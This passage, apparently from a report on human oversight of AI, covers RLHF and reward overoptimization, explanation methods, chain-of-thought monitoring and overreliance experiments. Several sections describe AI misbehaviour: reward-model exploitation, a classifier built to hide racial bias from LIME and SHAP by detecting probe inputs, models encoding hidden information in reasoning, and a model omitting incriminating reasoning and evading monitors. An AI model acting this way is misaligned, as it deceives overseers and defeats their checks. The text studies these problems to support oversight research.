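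The third stage also penalised the model for drifting away from the model produced by the first. For each answer, training tried to increase

reward − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer with a reward of 1.2 has become 100 times more likely than it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(100), or about 0.46, which leaves 0.74. An answer with a reward of 0.9 whose probability has not changed keeps all of it and now counts as the better one. The penalty holds the model near the kind of text that the reward model learned to judge.

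The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, 21% of answers from InstructGPT models contained made-up information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training did not reduce bias on the tests Ouyang and colleagues used.

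### Whose preferences, and when they stop counting

Ouyang and colleagues are unusually open about whose preferences they trained their models to follow. Most of the contractors who judged the models' outputs spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and most of those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but usually only one judged each comparison, so the data rarely shows where they would have disagreed.

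A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. However, the second group came from the same vendors, so the result is only weak evidence of what people with different languages or values would prefer.

The instructions given to contractors affected InstructGPT's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, an instruction that users who wanted a direct answer had no access to.

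In a single round of RLHF, people's influence ends at several points:

| Part of the system | Who or what determines it | When it stops changing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating instructions | The developer's researchers | When rating ends |
| Comparisons | The hired raters | When the reward model's training begins |
| Reward model | Training on the comparisons | Before the language model trains against it |
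| Language model | Training against the reward model | At release |

After release, users can rephrase a prompt or reject an answer, but this does not change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unless the developer records these actions and trains the model on that data.

### One batch or repeated rounds

A reward model is most reliable for outputs like those it was trained on, but reinforcement learning, by design, changes what the language model produces. Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 200 words and usually prefer the longer one because it contains more information. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Reinforcement learning then leads the language model to write 2,000-word answers, which score higher still. No rater has ever seen an answer that long, and the reward model hasn't been updated, so its scores for these answers are mostly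 guesses.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. With comparisons throughout training, raters would have seen the rallies and could have marked them down. The team used simulated raters for this test, and concluded that feedback should continue while the agent learns.

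Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem in language models. Because human comparisons would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against those smaller models. As optimisation continued, the language model's score from the gold model rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

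They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For this method, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (β here is unrelated to the penalty in InstructGPT). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Picking from 60,000 answers would raise the reward model's own score further but lower the gold score to about 1.16. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Reinforcement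 learning followed a slightly different curve that also rose and fell.

For quality to fall as the score rises, the reward model must involve systematic error, as with the 2,000-word answers, because random error alone would only make the gain smaller than the score suggests. If a score is true quality plus noise, the highest-scoring answer will be partly good and partly lucky. When the variance of true quality is four times that of the noise, an answer that scores 5 points above average should be about 4 points better than average.

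A drift penalty doesn't correct these errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

Some later methods train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are the measure of quality. Removing the reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimization, because a fixed set of comparisons covers only some of the outputs the model will later produce.

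Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified setting, the improvement over the starting model is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise this ceiling. With p set to 1 for simplicity, 1,000 comparisons support a K of about 7.6 and a million support about 14.5. A thousand times as many comparisons therefore raises the ceiling only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

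Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, all made by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Their proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without information about which answers are good. Repeated rounds break this assumption, because earlier judgements shape the model whose outputs people compare next. The slow logarithmic growth is therefore a limit on comparisons chosen in advance, and it does not show how much better repeated rounds would do.

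Developers can collect feedback and retrain a model in repeated rounds. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers, training a new reward model and then a new language model, and repeating the process. In practice, though, most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. Repeated rounds need raters who remain available and can judge answers as they improve.

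### Automatic judges and deployed users

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Developers have since replaced part of this labour with AI feedback and automatically checked rewards. In AI feedback, a language model compares the answers, often using principles that people have written. For automatically checked rewards, a program tests the result, for example by running new code against a set of tests.

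An automatic test doesn't lose accuracy just because the model's answers change, but it covers only what its author thought of. If the tests for a payment program never include a refund, training doesn't reward the model for handling refunds correctly. People still influence the model by writing the principles and tests, but they may never see the resulting answers.

A system can also learn from the people who use it once it is finished. Knox and Stone describe an early case, Cobot, a software agent that learned from rewards and punishments given by users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, the Cobot project had difficulties because users gave less feedback over time. They may have been bored, or Cobot may have begun doing what they wanted.

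InstructGPT used its early users in a more limited way. OpenAI trained the model on prompts that customers typed into its test interface, the Playground, and repeatedly notified them that it might do so. Customers therefore helped determine which questions the model was trained on, but the answers were judged by hired contractors, who could not see why a customer had asked.

Since 2025, some developers have also collected judgements from users. Researchers at Meta have studied reinforcement learning from user conversations, which treats a reply such as "shorter, please" as feedback on the previous answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. This avoids Cobot's problem, because programmers respond to suggestions as part of their work and don't have to remember to give feedback. It also keeps producing judgements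 of the current model's outputs, which a fixed batch of comparisons cannot do.

Users' behavior measures quality less directly than a rater's considered choice. A programmer may reject a good suggestion because it interrupted a thought, and the rejection alone does not show whether the code was wrong or badly timed. A programmer who accepts code with a hidden bug has rewarded the bug, so overreliance can feed back into training. Users' approval can also train a model to flatter or manipulate them. Users of a system trained this way also have less control than the people who painted corrections in Crayons, who saw at once what each stroke had changed. Developers have other reasons to keep weights fixed between releases, including the work of validating each new version and the risk that new training erases old skills.

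## How do explanation methods show what a model did?

People can influence a model by giving feedback, but they learn little about it. A contractor who ranks two answers never learns why the model wrote either one. Researchers developed explanation methods to supply that information. The earliest ones displayed the program's own rules.

### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on identifying and treating bacterial infections. It worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, to the rules that could establish it, and then to the facts those rules needed. When it could not work out a fact, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

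In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY instead of answering, MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. The organism was already known to be rod-shaped, to have a negative Gram stain (a standard laboratory test) and to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught it in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belonged to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displayed the higher goal of identifying the organism. HOW worked in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

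MYCIN could explain its advice because it recorded every goal, the rules it tried and the reason any rule failed. The developers had also built all the rules from 60 basic components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. MYCIN displayed the same rule that it ran, so editing that rule would have changed both the advice and the explanation.

These explanations were accurate but incomplete. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of a rule that combined the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug but omitted the reason, which is that the two drugs work better together against a serious infection. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traces such gaps to the rules, which condensed a deeper understanding of disease into links between findings and diagnoses. A doctor could confirm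 that MYCIN had followed a rule but could not learn from MYCIN why the rule was sound.

### Learned models and the DARPA programme

A neural network contains millions or billions of numbers, none of which stands for "negative Gram stain". Engineers can record every calculation the network makes, but nobody can tell from that record why it gave a particular answer. A separate procedure therefore has to produce the explanation, and it can be wrong about the model.

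DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015, as deep learning was spreading. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the goal as creating systems that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a programme update by Gunning (2017), lists questions that users ask, such as "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" To correct an error, users need influence over the system as well as information about it.

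*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the programme's three strategies. "Interpretable models" are readable from the start. "Model induction" treats the finished model as a black box and infers a simpler account from its behaviour. "Deep explanation" changes deep learning itself so that a network learns features people can understand.

When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that no universal solution existed, because different users need different explanations. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the contractor teams, similarly report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that explanations had to be closely tailored to each scenario. They also found that many agents trained by reinforcement learning performed well but were too brittle to lend themselves to explanation.

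### Models readable by design

People can read a short decision tree or a points system directly, as they could MYCIN's rules, so it needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use such models. She reasoned that if a separate explanation matched a complicated model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches in only 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader may not be able to tell which cases those are.

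Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Her main example was a set of three rules for predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. The rules predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool used in American courts.

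Her case is strongest for data like these, where each column has a meaning. It is weaker for images, because nobody has a short list of rules about pixel brightness that recognises a bird. A readable model can also be a bad one, but its faults are easier to find. Anyone can see that the three rules treat 19-year-old men and women differently, and can argue about whether a court should do that.

### LIME

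When an organisation already has a complicated model, it can try to approximate the model's behaviour around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME, in 2016. To explain why a spam filter flagged an email, LIME works as follows:

1. It makes many altered copies of the email, each with some words removed at random.
2. It runs the filter on every copy and records the spam probability.
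3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to these results, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and shows the words with the largest amounts.

Suppose the filter gives an email a spam probability of 0.90. Copies of it without "free" average about 0.40, while copies without "invoice" average about 0.88. LIME would show "free" as the main reason and give "invoice" little weight.

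LIME also works on photographs, where it hides patches of the image instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

The formula holds only near the original case, and somebody has to decide how near. That choice can change the reasons given for the same prediction. Because the copies are random, the reasons can also differ between runs, particularly when there are few copies.

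### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in 2017, divides a prediction among the features that produced it. It uses a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The method adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change it makes to the prediction.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a loan score of 0.8. With no information about the applicant the score would be 0.3, with income alone 0.5, and with debt alone 0.4. Two features can enter in two orders:

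| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Income therefore receives 0.3 and debt 0.2. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.3 to 0.8. For n features, the general formula for the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

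The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in that set, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those features. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ sets, or just over a million, so SHAP usually estimates the result from a sample or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model.

The shares are easy to misread. Debt receives 0.2 in the example, but removing the information about debt would lower the score by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5. Income and debt together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and Shapley's method splits this extra increase equally between them. A different model, which scores 0.6 for income alone and 0.5 for debt alone, has no such extra increase but produces the same shares of 0.3 and 0.2. An applicant who sees only the shares cannot tell which of the two models the bank uses. In 2024, Bilodeau, Jaques and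 colleagues proved a much more general result that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than guessing for working out how the output would respond if a feature changed.

Most models cannot run with a missing input, so SHAP typically represents "no information" with values from other people. This can create an applicant with a surgeon's job and a student's income, unlike anyone the model learned from. LIME can also create unrealistic cases, and in 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness in both methods. They built a classifier that judged real defendants by race but switched to a harmless feature when it detected an artificial case. LIME then attributed the classifier's decisions to the harmless feature, and SHAP often did too.

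### Gradient maps and scrambled weights

Gradient maps use a network's weights to explain how it classifies images. For each pixel, a program calculates how much the score for "bird" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2. The program then displays the pixels with the largest gradients as bright spots over the photograph. A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can be close to zero for an important pixel if the network is already almost certain. To avoid this, some later methods add up the gradients as a blank image is gradually changed into the photograph.

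An explanation is plausible if it looks like a good reason to a person, as a map that highlights the bird's beak does. It is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The snow behind the husky is an absurd reason for calling it a wolf, but the model did use it, so an explanation that highlights the snow is faithful but not plausible. Faithfulness is harder to check than plausibility. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers on the field's problems and found no agreement on what an explanation is and, in most cases, no correct answer to compare one with.

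In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found a way to test maps without knowing what a correct map looks like. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer closest to the output and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Maps from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that produces much sharper pictures, barely changed while the researchers scrambled the upper layers. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. A viewer could easily mistake the outline of a bird for evidence that the network had recognised one.

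Later work partly supported and partly qualified these results. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed mathematically in 2020 why several related methods largely ignore a network's later layers. In 2021, however, Yona and Greenfeld argued that the images had influenced the outcome. If the object is the only thing in a picture, any reasonable map will highlight it, whatever the weights are. Binder and colleagues added in 2023 that strong signals from the lower layers tend to survive when researchers scramble only the layers above, so even a good map should keep some of its shape. They also showed that a meaningless map can easily score high on the test. The test can therefore raise serious doubt about a method, but passing it is not evidence that a map is faithful.

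### Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences. Developers train many of them to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A chain of thought resembles MYCIN's explanations, which were translations of the rules the program ran, but the model generates it the same way it generates the answer. The model processes these steps as it writes the answer, so they can affect it, but they are not guaranteed to contain the real reasons for it.

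*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer early and then justify it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more words, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may encode information in its word choice that a human reader would miss. No single test covers all three problems, so researchers use different ones. To detect an early answer, they plant a cue and see whether the reasoning mentions it. To detect unrelated computation they alter the reasoning, and to detect hidden codes they paraphrase it. In both cases, they then check whether the answers get worse.

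Most of the numbers come from experiments with planted hints. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If 40 of 200 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 24 of those 40, the acknowledgement rate is 60%.

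*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this kind of test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Among the answers that hints had changed, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The overall rate also varied by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on which of three methods was used to classify the same 10,276 cases.

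Readers who see only the final answer miss even more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. Matching words is a crude measure, since a model can mention the professor who gave a hint without identifying the hint as the reason for its choice. Still, many products show only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so their users would miss much of this evidence.

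A model's written reasoning may be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. In one of its examples, a hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear. In another, a hint led the model to leave out glaciers and grasslands, which it had discussed without the hint. In such cases, the altered reasoning may have led to the answer. An overseer, however, would see only a strained argument and would not know that the hint had caused it.

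### How far the reasoning can be monitored

Developers also use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour, usually by having a second model read them. This requires the reasoning to be monitorable, meaning a reader can use it to detect the misbehaviour. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that showing reasoning is faithful does not establish that it is monitorable, or the reverse. They had a jury of three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It chose the right grade for 42% of the smallest model's analyses, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

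In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. All three of the monitor's jurors accepted this, even though the error was visible to them. A human expert rejected the claim because every function involved stops at the same null character.

The newest models may be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. It could also evade monitors in some tests, though OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety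 and security restrictions.

Monitorability also fell when nobody told the model to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. Astra often wrote shorter reasoning than Sol, sometimes almost none, and left out evidence the monitor needed. Most of the difference in monitorability between the two models disappeared when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning, but it remained in some tests. In one of these, on health questions, added information shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers in that test still cited the added information more often than Sol's did.

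Other developers have reported similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling the monitorability of its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", although the company still considers the model's reasoning readable and informative. They note that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. The companies are hard to compare because each uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman propose five measures that developers should publish, including how readable and how faithful the reasoning is, and found that none of the three companies reports all five. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning, because nobody can check the companies' figures without it.

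### Reading internal representations

OpenAI's overview concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its chain of thought. One possibility is to examine the numbers inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a piece of information from them. Li and colleagues fed a model its own written analyses of 200 pieces of code and trained probes to detect whether each analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability.

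Given one analysis with a step and one without it, the probes ranked the one with the step higher between 84% and 98% of the time. A classifier that saw only the text did about as well. Since the model had just reread that text, the probes may have detected what it was reading rather than how it had reached its answer.

Li and colleagues therefore neutralised the pattern of activity that the probe associated with identifying a vulnerability, then had the model analyse 59 pieces of code again. Its verdict changed in 15 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random patterns. This suggests that the pattern had some effect on the verdict, but the difference was modest and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An intervention like this gives better evidence of faithfulness than a probe alone because it tests whether the model uses the information, but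 it is still far from a readable account of why the model gave a particular answer.

### One explanation for every reader

LIME, SHAP and gradient maps calculate an explanation from the model and the case. They use no information about the reader, so a new loan officer and the engineer who built the model get the same chart. They also keep no record of what a reader has already seen or misunderstood.

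In 1982, Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that matched medical explanations to the user's expertise. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and each concept had a complexity score on the same scale. Unless a concept was especially important, the program left it out if it was below the user's level, and so obvious, or more than two points above it, and so too difficult. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones learned that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the steps involving bone breakdown and calcium in urine. A user at level 7 who asked about the bone breakdown got an explanation in terms of cells and chemical signals.

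The program adapted only to a number that the user typed in. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested that a fuller version could update its estimate of the user's knowledge during the conversation and correct it when the user asked about something the program had treated as known, but they left this out of their experiments. Such updating would have been useful to Druce and colleagues, who found almost forty years later that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often kept them despite explanations.

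A chat assistant is much more flexible than a chart because it can rewrite an explanation for a beginner and answer follow-up questions. But the model also generates the simpler version, which may be no more faithful than the original. The assistant also normally gets no information about what the user concluded from the explanation. If a loan officer reads debt's share of 0.2 as the amount the score would fall without the debt information, the next applicant's chart will have the same format, and the officer can repeat the mistake for years.

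## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

To find out whether explanations support oversight, researchers have to measure people's decisions. Checking whether people understand the explanations isn't enough, because a loan officer can make good or bad decisions whether or not they read a chart correctly. In a typical experiment, people work through cases with known answers and see an AI's suggestion for each one. Some also see an explanation. The researchers then check whether this group accepts more of the right suggestions and rejects more of the wrong ones than the others do.

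### Measuring the benefit

Suppose a person alone gets 80% of cases right, an AI alone gets 85%, and the two together get 83%. The AI has helped the person, but they have not achieved complementarity, which would require the pair to do better than either does alone. If only accuracy mattered, the AI should decide alone, but there may be legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved.

An overall score can also rise while people catch fewer errors. Suppose an AI gives 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones in 100 cases. If a person accepts 80 of the right answers and corrects 3 of the wrong ones, the pair scores 83. If an explanation then makes the AI more convincing, the person might accept 83 of the right answers but correct only 1 of the wrong ones. The score rises to 84, but the share of wrong answers that the person accepts rises from 80% to 93%. Researchers usually report this share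 as overreliance, even though it includes cases that the person could not have solved alone. To judge an explanation, they need to compare people's decisions with and without it, using the same AI, and to look at right and wrong suggestions separately.

Early results made explanations look more useful than they were because the AI was much more accurate than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations improved people's performance but the AI alone would have done better. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's predictions and explanations, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. People would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI, so any explanation that encouraged agreement would have seemed useful.

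### Explanations that persuade

Bansal's team removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. In two tasks, people judged whether 50 reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

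All participants except an unaided group saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually words that LIME had identified as influential. For logic questions, it was a short written argument that one of the researchers had prepared.

People and AI together did better than either did alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not measurably improve the results. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the suggested answer. The difference between 89% and 88% was not significant.

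On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations for the suggested answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, a difference not visible in the overall scores. One-sided evidence can easily have this effect, because a reader who sees the praise highlighted at the start of a review may stop before reaching a complaint at the end. On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's performance on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy.

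Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the suggestions it was unsure about, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. Highlights chosen by a person did not improve accuracy either, but on beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation improves accuracy.

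### Readable formulas and missed mistakes

LIME only approximates a model, so people might do better if they could see the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula based on either two or eight features of each apartment. Some people saw the whole formula, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom. Others saw only the features and the predicted price. The predictions were identical for all groups on nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

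In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula understood it best, as measured by how well they guessed its predictions. However, on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though everyone would have been more accurate, on average, by following the model.

The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, which was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it had no true price, but people with no model gave lower estimates than every group that had one. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to resemble those elsewhere in the United States, produced the same pattern.

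The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. In the fourth, it disappeared among people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who did not get the message still corrected the model less when they could see the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

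The formula did help the researchers, who could design the odd apartment because they saw that the model overvalued bathrooms. This fits Rudin's argument that faults are easier to find in a readable model, but it also limits that argument. People studying a model have time to imagine strange cases, but a person pricing one apartment after another may not notice one.

### Making people think first

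Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw its suggestion, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. In the cognitive forcing designs, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

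These interruptions reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost by using the AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary explanations, which implies that people also made fewer correct choices when the AI was right. A hospital might accept this tradeoff if missing the AI's errors is dangerous, but forced thinking did not make people generally better at telling good advice from bad.

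The paper offers mixed evidence that people disliked the designs that helped them most, though it is often remembered for that finding. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the ordinary designs 3.78 out of 5 and the forced-thinking designs 3.62, which is not a significant difference. But they found the forced-thinking designs more complex, and across the AI-assisted designs, higher ratings for preference and trust went with worse performance when the AI was wrong.

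Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right despite bad advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

By 2022, many researchers had concluded that explanations either fail to reduce overreliance or increase it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argued in response that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking.

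A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose an AI is right with probability q, a correct answer earns a bonus b, and checking always leads to the correct answer but costs effort worth c. Accepting the AI's answer earns q × b on average, while checking earns b − c. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

c < (1 − q) × b

If an AI is right 80% of the time and the bonus is $0.50, checking its answer is worthwhile for people who value the effort at less than 10 cents. With a one-cent bonus, the limit falls to 0.2 cents. The limit also falls as the AI improves, to one cent at 98% accuracy with a $0.50 bonus. An explanation can help by reducing the effort needed to check.

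Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve alone. It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, so the theory did not predict how hard a task has to be for the path to help. Other results supported the theory. Overreliance was higher when the explanation listed the steps in words ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted them, and lower when each correct maze earned $0.50 instead of $0.01. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in a version where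 the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, but that group had only 15 people.

This theory accounts well for the studies in which explanations failed to help. Checking the highlights in a beer review still requires reading the review, and checking an argument about a logic question requires working through the same logic. In the meal experiment, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Its figures on replacements did not reveal this error, so people had to notice the missing ingredient themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that forced thinking changes the balance of effort by making quick acceptance harder.

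It explains harm less well. It predicts that people will ignore an explanation that is too much trouble to check and behave as though they had seen only the suggestion. This happened with the written directions for mazes. But the highlights in beer reviews seem to have made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and the apartment formula made people worse at correcting a bad price. Persuasion and distraction explain these two results better than a calculation about effort.

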